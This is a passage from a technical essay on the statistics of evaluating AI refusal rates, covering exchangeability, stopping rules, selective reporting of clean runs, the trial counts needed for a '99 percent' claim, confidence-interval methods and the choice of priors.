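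De Finetti's representation theorem concerns a series of such trials that could go on without end. If the assessor judges it exchangeable, there is exactly one curve p(θ) such that any particular sequence of k failures and n − k refusals has the probability

∫₀¹ θᵏ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × p(θ) dθ

This is the binomial likelihood averaged over a prior. An assessor who cares only about the number of failures therefore reasons as if the model had a fixed failure rate and they had a prior for it. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that this prior expresses beliefs about the long-run share of failures. The theorem does not determine which prior the assessor should have.

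De Finetti took the result as a reason to stop talking about unknown chances. He thought that only the assessor's predictions were real and that θ was a convenient way to organize them. Other Bayesians, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, keep both degrees of belief and physical chances, but the arithmetic is the same under both views.

Exchangeable trials need not be independent. Under the uniform prior, the chance of a refusal is one half on the first trial and rises to two thirds on the second if the first was a refusal. If the assessor treated the trials as independent, earlier results would not change the prediction, so testing would be pointless.

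*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) stresses that exchangeability expresses a person's information and is not a physical property of the series. Suppose a developer sends 200 harmful requests in English and then 100 in Somali. The developer may expect more failures in the last 100, so the order matters to them. An outside assessor who receives the 300 results shuffled and unlabeled has no reason to expect a failure at one position more than another, and can treat the results as exchangeable.

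When an assessor judges the trials exchangeable, the order of the results doesn't affect the update. If the model refuses 297 requests and then fails on the last three, the update is the same as for three scattered failures. An assessor who sees the cluster and suspects that somebody changed the model during the test no longer considers the trials exchangeable, and needs a calculation that allows the failure rate to change.

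De Finetti did not think rationality requires anyone to judge trials exchangeable, according to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016). For trials of different kinds he developed partial exchangeability, in which order is irrelevant within each kind but trials of different kinds are not interchangeable. The assessor in the example would then have separate failure rates for English and Somali. Refusals in English could still raise the probability of refusals in Somali, by analogy, but by less than refusals in Somali would. Near-copies of a single prompt also need separate treatment, because their results tend to agree.

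### When the developer stops testing

Developers do not always fix the number of trials in advance. They may stop when the budget runs out, when the model fails, or when the results look good enough. Bayesians and frequentists disagree about whether the reason for stopping affects the evidence.

Suppose two developers each record 299 refusals followed by one failure. One had planned to run 300 trials, while the other had planned to continue until the model failed. Both want to show that the failure rate is below 1 percent, using a significance test with a 5 percent cut-off. They each calculate how probable a result at least this good would be if the rate were exactly 1 percent.

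If the failure rate is 1 percent, the developer who planned 300 trials had about a 20 percent chance of a result at least this good, meaning no more than one failure, so the result is far from significant. For the developer who was waiting for a failure, a result at least this good means at least 299 trials before the first failure, which has a probability of 4.95 percent. This developer can reject the 1 percent rate, even though the two records are identical.

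*The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023) gives a standard version of the puzzle with fruit flies. A biologist catches nine flies with white eyes and three with red eyes, and wants to know whether half of the population has white eyes. The p-value is about 0.07 if the biologist planned to catch 12 flies and about 0.03 if the biologist planned to stop at the third red-eyed one.

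For a Bayesian, the developers' plans make no difference. If a developer plans to run 300 trials, the probability of exactly one failure is 300 × θ × (1 − θ)²⁹⁹, because the failure could come on any of the 300 trials. If the developer instead plans to stop at the first failure, the probability that it comes on trial 300 is θ × (1 − θ)²⁹⁹. The factor of 300 is the same for every value of θ, so it cancels when the assessor compares failure rates. Starting from the uniform prior, both developers get Beta(2, 300) and a probability of about 80 percent that θ is below 0.01.

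This follows from the likelihood principle, which holds that the results should change belief in each hypothesis only through its likelihood. The statistician L. J. Savage, quoted in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), first heard in 1952 that stopping rules were irrelevant and thought the idea a scandal, but later found it hard to believe that anyone could resist it.

There is an exception when the reason for stopping is itself evidence about θ. If the developer stopped the test because a colleague had just seen the model fail in another test, an assessor who learns this has evidence about θ that is not in the 300 results.

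Frequentists object that ignoring the stopping rule lets researchers keep testing until they get the answer they want. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), a post on an error statistics blog, argues that the stopping rule matters because it changes how often the test leads to a wrong conclusion, and so what the test can show, not because of what experimenters privately intend.

Bayesian analysis partly solves the problem of developers choosing when to stop testing. Suppose a model fails 2 percent of the time, and its developer keeps testing until the results favour 1 percent over 2 percent by 20 to 1. The chance of ever reaching that ratio is at most 5 percent, however long the testing goes on, because each failure lowers the ratio. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves more generally that, under suitable conditions, the chance of the ratio ever reaching 1/α in favour of a false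 alternative is at most α.

The limit gives little protection when the developer aims for weak evidence. Fletcher considers a biologist who stops after seven flies, or sooner if the flies favour a white-eyed share of 60 percent over one of 50 percent by any margin. Even if the true share is 50 percent, the biologist will end up with evidence for 60 percent about 73 percent of the time. A Bayesian would reply that this evidence is usually very slight, and that the likelihood ratio shows how slight it is. Fletcher thinks the procedure's unreliability should also count against the evidence.

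The Bayesian position is also safest when the prior expresses what the assessor actually believes. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) shows that the usual guarantees can fail for priors chosen by default or for convenience, and that stopping early on good results makes the conclusion more sensitive to the prior. A developer who chose the uniform prior for simplicity should therefore disclose the stopping rule too.

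### Reporting only the clean run

Whatever the answer on stopping rules, neither side excuses a developer who leaves results out. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1 percent. Its developer runs a test of 299 harmful prompts up to five times, with fresh prompts each time, and publishes the first clean run. A single run is clean with a probability of 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5 percent. The chance of getting a clean run within five attempts is

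1 − (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹)⁵ ≈ 0.22

The developer has a 22 percent chance of getting a perfect score to publish, but a reader who sees only that score would think the chance was 5 percent.

*"Intentions" is the new code word for "error probabilities"* (2015), from the same blog, criticizes the likelihood principle for having no place for information about trying again and cherry-picking. A Bayesian can reply that, in this case, the published run is only part of the data. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, defines the overall support for a hypothesis as its probability given the total evidence, which here includes the runs that the developer left out.

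Suppose the first four runs had 12 failures in total and the fifth had none. With a uniform prior, the fifth run alone gives a 95 percent probability that θ is below 0.01, while all 1,495 trials together give about 73 percent.

If a reader knows that the developer was prepared to try five times but not what happened in the other runs, the relevant probability is that of getting a clean run within five attempts. This is almost certain for a failure rate of 0.1 percent and has a 22 percent chance for a rate of 1 percent, so the announcement favours the lower rate by about 4.5 to 1, compared with about 15 to 1 for a single planned run. Under the uniform prior, the probability that θ is below 0.01 drops from 95 to about 90 percent.

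If the developer would have kept repeating the test until a run had no failures, such a run would eventually have occurred at any failure rate below 100 percent. The announcement of that run alone would then be no evidence about the rate.

*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) argues that hiding a stopping rule cannot fool a reader who relies on the likelihood ratio. This is true only if the experimenter reports all the data. A developer who stops early but publishes every trial gives a Bayesian reader everything needed for the update, unlike one who publishes only the best of five runs. A system card should therefore give the number of runs and the number of failures in each, including any abandoned runs.

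### Retesting after the model has changed

Developers often have a legitimate reason to repeat a test. They find failures, retrain the model and test it again. The retrained model is a different system from the one that failed, with its own failure rate. Laplace makes a similar point about a game of heads or tails in which someone replaces the coin before every throw, so past throws don't help predict the next one.

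A retrained model usually shares most of its behaviour with the old version, though. If the retraining had no effect on how the model handles harmful requests, the second test is another attempt with the same failure rate. A developer who tests up to five versions, all with a failure rate of 1 percent, and releases the first one to pass 299 prompts has the same 22 percent chance of publishing a clean run as the developer who never changed the model.

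How confident the developer should be after the clean retest therefore depends on how likely the change was to work. Suppose the old version failed 1 percent of the time, and the developer thinks retraining is equally likely to have cut this to 0.1 percent or to have done nothing. If the new version passes 299 fresh prompts, the probability that the retraining worked rises from 50 to about 94 percent. If the developer had given it only a 10 percent chance of working, the same result would raise that to about 62 percent.

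The developer should publish the earlier results and describe what changed, so that readers can make this judgement themselves. Hosted models can also change without a new name, and an assessor should not pool trials from before and after such a change as if they tested the same model. If the developer used the old failures in retraining, the retest also needs new prompts, because the model may have learned to refuse those prompts and little else.

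## How many tests a 99 percent claim needs

A model has to refuse 299 harmful requests in a row to support the claim "at least 99 percent" with 95 percent confidence. If it fails once, the developer needs 473 trials in total, and if it fails three times, 773. These numbers hold only if the trials are independent, the grader makes no mistakes, and the requests are a random sample from the population named in the claim. Real tests meet these conditions only roughly, partly because many prompts are near-copies of each other, so it is safest to treat the numbers as minimums.

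### A clean run of 299

The number comes from asking how easily a model that falls just short of the claim could pass the test. Its failure rate θ would be barely above 1 percent, and it would have a clean run of n trials with a probability of about 0.99ⁿ. The developer wants this probability to be at most 5 percent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 299. A model that fails 2 percent of the time passes all 299 trials only about once in 420 attempts, and one that fails 3 percent of the time does so about once in 9,000.

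The same calculation, run backwards, turns any clean run into a confidence bound, the highest failure rate that the run leaves reasonably possible:

θ_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate for two common test sizes. With no failures in 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57 percent, or one failure in 174 requests. With none in 2,100, it is 0.14 percent, or one in 701. If developers calculated this bound for many models, at least 95 percent of the bounds would be at or above the true failure rate of the model tested. The 95 percent is not the probability that a particular model's failure rate is below its bound, because calculating that would require a prior.

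With a uniform prior, the probability that θ is below 0.01 reaches 95 percent at 298 refusals. This is one fewer than the confidence bound requires, because the uniform prior acts as one extra refusal. The two methods agree this closely only for that prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that even priors meant to express no information can give conflicting results when a test finds no events.

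Statistical software may give a third answer. By default it usually calculates a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end. After a clean run the lower end is zero, and the true failure rate can't be below that. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the "95 percent" interval therefore gives 97.5 percent confidence. A developer who relies on this interval needs 368 clean trials to get the upper end below 1 percent.

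### The rule of three

There is a quick way to estimate the bound. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. The condition (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05 then becomes nθ ≈ 3, which gives the rule of three:

θ_upper ≈ 3 / n

After 300 refusals in a row, the failure rate is below about 3/300, or 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

The rule comes from medicine, where doctors have to interpret trials in which nobody was harmed. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations, provided they had treated more than 30 patients. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule back to 1975 in the medical literature.

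| Claim | Clean trials for 90 percent confidence | For 95 percent | For 99 percent | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 99 percent | 230 | 299 | 459 | 300 |
| At least 99.9 percent | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3,000 |
| At least 99.99 percent | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 30,000 |

Each additional nine in the claim multiplies the number of trials needed by ten, while going from 95 to 99 percent confidence increases it by only about half. A run of 520 trials with no failures strongly supports "at least 99 percent", but it does little to support "at least 99.9 percent", because Kaur calculates that a model with a failure rate of 0.1 percent would pass all 520 trials 59 percent of the time. Counting much rarer failures directly soon becomes impractical.

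### How much confidence is enough

The arithmetic doesn't require a 95 percent confidence level. Kaur derives a standard from the harm of releasing an unsafe model and the harm of delaying a safe one. The developer should release the model only if the probability that it is unsafe, multiplied by the harm of releasing an unsafe model, is no more than the probability that it is safe, multiplied by the harm of delaying a safe one.

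Suppose an unsafe model would fail 1 percent of the time and a safe one 0.5 percent, and a regulator starts with even odds on which one is being tested. Each refusal multiplies the odds in favor of the safe model by 0.995/0.99. If releasing the unsafe model would be ten times as bad as a delay, the odds have to reach ten to one, which takes 458 refusals in a row. If it would be a hundred times as bad, it takes 915.

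A clean run of 299 shifts these odds by a factor of only about 4.5, so it would meet neither standard.

### When the model fails during the test

If the model fails during the test, the developer can still support the claim with more trials. The question is now how likely a model with a 1 percent failure rate would be to do at least this well. For k failures in n trials, the requirement is:

P(k or fewer failures in n trials if θ = 0.01) ≤ 0.05

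The left side is the sum of the binomial probabilities for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k failures.

| Failures | Total trials for 95 percent confidence | Total trials for 95 percent probability, uniform prior | Observed refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 298 | 100% |
| 1 | 473 | 472 | 99.79% |
| 2 | 628 | 627 | 99.68% |
| 3 | 773 | 772 | 99.61% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 1,692 | 99.41% |

The first failure raises the number of trials required by 174, the second by another 155 and the third by another 145. The rule of three no longer applies after a failure, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this loss of simplicity as one of the rule's main shortcomings.

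The confidence figures hold only if the developer decides in advance how many trials to run. Suppose the developer plans to stop at 299 trials if there are no failures, but to continue to 473 after one failure, 628 after two and 773 after three. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent then has four chances to pass, and will pass about 11 percent of the time instead of 5. The developer can no longer claim 95 percent confidence. Kaur recommends that developers register their sampling plan and decision criteria before they decide anything about release.

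### An observed rate of 99 percent

Refusing 99 out of 100 harmful requests is weak evidence that a model's true refusal rate is at least 99 percent. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the model's failure rate runs from 0.03 to 5.4 percent. With a uniform prior, the probability that the true refusal rate is at least 99 percent is 27 percent.

A larger test with the same observed rate helps surprisingly little:

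| Result | Probability of "at least 99 percent", uniform prior | Claim supported with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99 refusals in 100 | 27% | At least 95.3 percent |
| 990 refusals in 1,000 | 42% | At least 98.3 percent |
| 9,900 refusals in 10,000 | 47% | At least 98.8 percent |

The posterior curve peaks at the observed failure rate, here 1 percent. More trials make the curve narrower, but about half of its area stays above 1 percent, so they never raise the probability of the 99 percent claim above about one half. In small tests the probability is lower, because the true failure rate can be several points above 1 percent but at most one point below it.

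A claim of "at least 99 percent" needs an observed refusal rate above 99 percent. The model can fail at most four times in 1,000 trials (an observed rate of 99.6 percent) or 83 times in 10,000 (99.17 percent). If a system card reports a refusal rate of 99 percent on 10,000 prompts, that is good evidence that the true rate is *about* 99 percent, since the failure rate probably lies between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. The chance that the true rate is *at least* 99 percent is only about even.

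### Good models that miss the standard

A model that meets the claim can still fail the test. If its failure rate is 0.5 percent, half of what the claim allows, it has only a 22 percent chance (0.995²⁹⁹) of completing 299 trials without a failure.

The chance that a test gives the right positive result is its statistical power. A developer can increase it by planning a longer test that allows some failures. Each test below gives a model with a 1 percent failure rate no more than a 5 percent chance of passing:

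| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if θ is 0.5 percent | If θ is 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 97% |
| 773 | 3 | 46% | 99% |
| 1,941 | 12 | 82% | Over 99.9% |

A developer who expects a failure rate of about 0.1 percent can plan for 473 trials and be fairly confident of passing. If the expected rate is 0.5 percent, the developer should plan for nearly 2,000.

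Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for planning such a test, in a report on systems that detect obstacles on railway tracks. For a 5 percent chance of passing a model at the limit θ₀ and an 80 percent chance of passing a model with a lower failure rate θ₁, it becomes:

n ≥ (1.645 × √(θ₀(1 − θ₀)) + 0.84 × √(θ₁(1 − θ₁)))² / (θ₀ − θ₁)²

With θ₀ = 0.01 and θ₁ = 0.005, the formula gives about 1,990 trials, close to the 1,941 in the table. The number rises steeply as the true failure rate approaches the 1 percent limit, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between θ₀ and θ₁. If the true failure rate is 0.8 percent, the developer needs about 14,200 trials.

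Failing such a test does not show that the claim is false. A model that fails once in 299 trials has an observed failure rate of 0.33 percent, which is below the 1 percent the claim allows, but the developer doesn't yet have enough evidence to support the claim.

### Estimating the rate

A developer who wants to say that a model refuses "about 99 percent" of harmful requests needs an estimate with a small margin of error. For a 95 percent interval that extends a distance d on each side of the estimate, the usual formula is:

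n ≥ (1.96 / d)² × θ(1 − θ)

If θ is about 1 percent and the developer wants to estimate it to within half a percentage point, this gives about 1,520 trials. Wiesbrock uses a simpler version for rare failures that omits the factor (1 − θ) and gives almost the same answer. Halving the margin to a quarter of a point quadruples the number of trials, to about 6,100.

To use the formula, the developer has to guess θ before the test, and the number of tests required depends on that guess. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives sample sizes for checking automated text classifiers against human judgements. To measure a success rate to within 2.5 percentage points, a researcher needs 314 cases if the true rate is 95 percent, but 983 if it is 80 percent. A developer who plans for a 99 percent refusal rate and finds a lower one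 will have a wider margin of error than expected.

### Comparing two models

Developers also want to show that a new model fails less often than the old one. This takes far more trials than supporting a claim about one model, because chance affects both results. If each model gets its own sample of n requests, the standard formula for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference is:

n ≥ (1.645 + 0.84)² × (θ₁(1 − θ₁) + θ₂(1 − θ₂)) / (θ₁ − θ₂)²

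Kaur considers a failure rate that falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, because safety reports most often claim a 50 percent reduction. Detecting this drop takes 3,679 trials per model, or 4,670 if the test must also be able to detect whether the new model is worse. With 3,679 trials each, the old model should fail about 37 times and the new one about 18 times, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. With 299 trials each, the expected numbers of failures are about 3 and 1.5, so either model could easily fail less often than the other.

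Kaur simulated this comparison for eight published sets of test questions. AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful prompts, would detect the halving only 22.6 percent of the time. The largest set, with 2,100 questions, would detect it 59.3 percent of the time. If a model refuses all 520 AdvBench prompts, that is more than enough to support a claim of "at least 99 percent" for that model, but the set is still much too small to show that a model has improved.

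Developers can reduce these numbers by giving both models the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain that the same questions tend to be difficult for different models, so the effect of a hard or easy set of prompts partly cancels out. The reduction depends on how often the two models fail on the same prompts.

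### Separate claims for each kind of request

A model with an overall refusal rate of 99 percent can still fail often in one category. Wiesbrock gives the example of an obstacle detection system that must miss no more than one person in 100 million. The system could meet this limit on average while missing people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin. Wiesbrock argues that it should have to meet the limit for each group.

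If a developer claims a refusal rate of at least 99 percent for each of ten categories of harmful request, each category needs its own 299 trials without a failure, or 2,990 in total. A model that fails more than 1 percent of the time in even one category still has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, because it would have to get through that category's 299 trials without a failure. But a model that fails only 0.1 percent of the time in every category also has only about a 5 percent chance of passing, so to pass good models reliably, the developer would have to allow some failures and run more trials.

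The opposite mistake is to calculate a bound for each category and then average the bounds. Suppose a developer runs 30 trials in each of ten equally common categories, with no failures. Each category's bound is 9.5 percent, so the average is too. But all 300 trials together give a bound of 1 percent on the overall failure rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that, in general, combining several rule-of-three bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the individual bounds.

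### Choosing an interval method

Many published evaluations give no margin of error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16 percent of which reported any statistics. When evaluators do report an interval, the method they use to calculate it can matter a great deal because refusal rates are so close to 100 percent.

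The textbook method is the normal approximation, also known as the Wald interval. It takes the observed failure rate, p, and adds and subtracts a margin:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This assumes that observed rates scatter around the true rate in a symmetrical bell curve, which is roughly true if the test has produced many failures and many refusals. But if the model never fails, p and the margin are both zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the test had proved that the model always refuses. With one failure in 100 trials, the lower end of the interval is a negative failure rate, which is impossible.

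The Wilson interval avoids this by estimating the scatter differently. The normal approximation calculates it from the observed rate. Wilson's method takes each possible true rate θ, calculates how much results would scatter if θ were correct, and keeps θ if the observed rate is close enough:

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

The result is similar to adding about four imaginary trials, half of them failures, which pulls the estimate away from zero.

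The exact interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the binomial formula instead of a bell curve. It includes every failure rate that would give at least a 2.5 percent chance of seeing the observed number of failures or more, and at least a 2.5 percent chance of seeing that number or fewer. A fourth option is a credible interval, which contains the middle 95 percent of the posterior distribution.

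| | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 300 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 1.3% | 0 to 1.2% | 0 to 1.2% |
| 1 failure in 100 | −1.0 to 3.0% | 0.2 to 5.4% | 0.0 to 5.4% | 0.2 to 5.4% |
| 3 failures in 300 | −0.1 to 2.1% | 0.3 to 2.9% | 0.2 to 2.9% | 0.4 to 2.9% |
| How often the interval contains a true rate of 1 percent, in tests of 100 trials | 63% | 92% | 98% | 92% |

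The last row gives each method's coverage, which should be 95 percent. The normal approximation falls far short, mainly because more than a third of these tests have no failures and so produce an interval of zero width. With 300 trials, its coverage is still about 80 percent. Nearly all the misses are tests with zero or one failure, where the whole interval lies below 1 percent. In about one test in five, a developer who trusted these intervals would wrongly conclude that the model fails less than 1 percent of the time.

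Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage on 80,000 simulated evaluations of language models, with between 3 and 100 questions each. With 100 questions, the 95 percent interval from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time. This is much better than 63 percent because they drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so few were close to either end. For high success rates, Anglin found that coverage with fewer than 50 cases was often below 90 percent and sometimes 60 percent or lower.

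Another popular method, the bootstrap, draws many new samples from the recorded results and measures how much the rate varies between them. It has the same flaw, since samples drawn from a run with no failures contain none either. Bowyer and colleagues, Anglin, and Arawjo all advise against the standard bootstrap for small tests.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a credible interval from a uniform prior. They consider the exact interval too cautious because it is usually wider than necessary. Anglin finds the Wilson and exact intervals both reasonable. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes the Wilson interval for testing AI agents, where evaluators may run each task only a few times.

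Some evaluators already use the Wilson interval. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) reports how often language models responded in various protective ways to a single scenario, with 30 trials for each combination of model and setting. Several models showed a given behavior in all 30 trials, and the Wilson interval for their true rate runs from 88.6 to 100 percent. A perfect score on 30 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 11 percent.

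For the claim "at least 99 percent", however, there is good reason to prefer the exact method. A one-sided Wilson bound would accept the claim after 268 trials without a failure, and a model with a 1 percent failure rate would pass that test nearly 7 percent of the time. The exact bound requires 299 such trials, which keeps that chance below 5 percent. Its caution is a drawback for someone who wants the narrowest accurate estimate, but it suits a developer who has promised that failures are no more common than stated.

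## How much the prior decides

The figure of 298 clean trials assumes a uniform prior. A different prior changes the number of trials needed, sometimes greatly.

### One claim under four priors

Suppose the claim is that θ is below 0.01 with 95 percent probability, and the model never fails during the test. Four beta priors, all updated in the same way, then require these clean runs:

| Prior | Average failure rate | Probability that θ is below 0.01 before testing | Clean trials needed |
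|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1% | 298 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6% | About 190 |
| Sceptical, Beta(5, 95) | 5% | 0.3% | 814 |
| Earlier model, Beta(2, 200) | 1% | 60% | 272 |

The Jeffreys prior follows a rule that the statistician Harold Jeffreys designed to give the same answer whether the assessor works with the failure rate or the odds of failure. Its U-shaped curve puts extra weight on failure rates near 0 and 1. The first few refusals remove the weight near 1 and leave the weight near 0, so the assessor needs about a third fewer trials than with the uniform prior.

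The sceptical prior suits someone who has seen similar models fail about 5 times in 100. The last prior is based on an earlier model that failed on 20 requests and refused 2,000. The developer counts each old trial as a tenth of a new one, which gives 2 failures and 200 refusals.

The number of trials a prior requires depends mostly on how much probability it puts near the 1 percent limit, so its average failure rate is a poor guide. Beta(2, 200) has an average of 1 percent and needs only 26 fewer trials than the uniform prior, whose average is 50 percent. A run with no failures quickly rules out very high failure rates, but telling 0.8 percent from 1.2 percent takes many more trials.

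In a Beta(a, b) prior, a works like a count of failures seen before the test. For the claim to reach 95 percent probability, b has to be 299 if a is 1, 472 if a is 2, and 909 if a is 5. The prior supplies part of b, and clean trials supply the rest. Beta(2, 200) starts with 200 of the 472, so the test needs 272 clean trials.

### A model that might never fail

Unlike these four priors, Haldane's prior gives some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. It puts one half on θ = 0 and spreads the other half evenly between 0 and 1. With this prior, 16 trials without a failure are enough for a 95 percent probability that θ is below 0.01.

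Sixteen refusals are weak evidence, since a model with a 1 percent failure rate would pass 16 trials 85 percent of the time. The strong conclusion in favor of "never fails" comes from the other half of the prior, where most of the alternatives are models that fail often. That half puts 99 percent of its weight on failure rates above 1 percent, and half of its weight on rates above 50 percent. A model drawn at random from it would have only a 1 in 17 chance of refusing 16 requests in a row.

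Suppose the assessor replaces the uniform half of the prior with a single failure rate of one in 10,000 requests. A model with that rate has a 97 percent chance of passing 298 trials, so passing them all raises the probability of "never fails" only from 50 to about 51 percent. Under Haldane's prior, it would rise to 99.7 percent. Raising it to 95 percent under the new prior would take about 29,400 trials without a failure, or about 2.9 million if the alternative rate were one in a million. Both possibilities in this prior already satisfy "at least 99 percent", so the assessor was certain of that claim before the first trial.

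Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) warn in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a prior that looks pessimistic before testing can produce optimistic conclusions afterwards. For example, if an assessor assumes that any imperfect system fails nearly all the time, a single success is almost enough to establish perfection.

Software engineers have long disputed whether "never fails" deserves any prior probability. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, describe a "statistical" camp, which wants reliability claims backed by inference from realistic testing, and a "perfectionist" camp. Strigini and Povyakalo try to combine the two, arguing that detailed analysis or proof sometimes produces fault-free software if the product is simple enough, and that an assessor can put a probability on this. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative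 claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, also consider perfection only for software simple enough to be "possibly perfect", and add that nobody can be certain that it is.

A large language model is not simple in this sense, and no one has proved that any model always refuses. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran fixed prompts many times and found failures in every model it tested. In its first phase, about 5.5 percent of responses were failures even at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. An assessor who gives "never fails" a probability of one half needs a reason to think the new model differs from all the models tested.

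### Laws with zero probability

A uniform prior has the opposite problem, because no run of refusals can make "never fails" probable. The systems in Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) likewise gave every universal law a probability of zero in a world with infinitely many objects, whatever the finite evidence.

Under the rule of succession, after 298 refusals, the chance that the next million trials are all refusals is 0.03 percent, and for an endless series it is zero. Carnap accepted this and argued that people who rely on laws don't need them to hold everywhere. An engineer building a bridge needs confidence that the laws of mechanics will hold for that bridge, and perhaps for the others in the engineer's career. A developer could similarly say that a model will face a limited number of harmful requests before its successor replaces it.

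Jeffreys had given a different answer decades earlier, partly in work with the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch. Scientists do become confident in general laws, so a prior that makes this impossible misdescribes how they reason. Jeffreys and Wrinch proposed giving every clearly stated law some positive probability, with more for simpler laws. The probabilities of infinitely many laws can still add up to 1, for example if the first gets 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. "The failure rate is zero" is a simple hypothesis, so it would get some positive probability.

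This reply shows that an assessor can give "never fails" a nonzero probability. It doesn't establish how large that probability should be for a language model, or how to spread the remaining probability across nonzero failure rates. The 16-trial result came entirely from how Haldane's prior spreads that remainder.

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the principle that probabilities of 0 and 1 should be reserved for statements that are true or false by logic alone. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter to the Church of Scotland, in which he begged its assembly to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

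Suppose a developer is sure that the failure rate cannot exceed 2 percent and spreads the prior evenly from 0 to 2 percent. If the model then fails 100 times in 1,000 trials, the posterior will be concentrated just below 2 percent. It will still give zero probability to 10 percent, the observed failure rate.

The uniform prior breaks Cromwell's rule because it gives zero probability to the claim that the AI never fails. This does little harm if the claim is only that the failure rate θ is below 0.01, because the prior still gives weight to failure rates arbitrarily close to zero.

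### The least favourable prior

All these examples need a complete curve, and few people can honestly supply one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, write that it is hard to get even one or two points on the curve from an expert. In one of their cases, the software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. Regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident in the stricter figure could treat the looser one as certain.

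Bishop and colleagues introduced a method now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessor reports the worst result that any of them gives.

Suppose an assessor is 99 percent confident that a model fails on at most one request in 1,000, and will say nothing more. The least favourable prior puts 99 percent on a failure rate of exactly 0.001 and the other 1 percent on a model that fails every time. The chance that the model fails on the next request is then

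0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 percent. Almost all of this comes from the 1 percent of doubt. Bishop and colleagues call the method's conservatism "very unforgiving" until the assessor adds extensive evidence of operation without failures.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, add that evidence in a study of driverless cars. The assessor states a probability w that the failure rate is at most some target ε, which is stricter than the limit in the claim. After a clean run, the least favourable prior puts w exactly at ε and the rest just above the limit, where a bad system is hardest to detect. For a limit of 0.01 and a posterior probability of 95 percent, the number of clean trials is:

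n ≥ ln(19 × (1 − w) / w) / ln((1 − ε) / 0.99)

The 19 appears because 95 percent corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. With a target of one failure in 1,000, the formula gives:

| Prior confidence that θ is at most 0.001 | Clean trials needed for "at least 99 percent" |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 90% | 83 |

Cautious reasoning can therefore require fewer trials than the standard 299 if the assessor has good grounds for confidence beforehand. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show that these cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The researchers' method requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90 percent confident that the cars are 100 times safer than humans, and 476 million if that confidence is only 10 percent.

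The stated belief also limits what testing can establish. If an assessor says only "I am 90 percent confident that θ is at most 0.01", the least favourable prior puts 90 percent at exactly 0.01 and 10 percent just above it. A clean run, however long, is about equally likely at either rate, so the probability of the claim stays at about 90 percent. To raise it, the assessor needs some reason to believe that θ is below 0.01.

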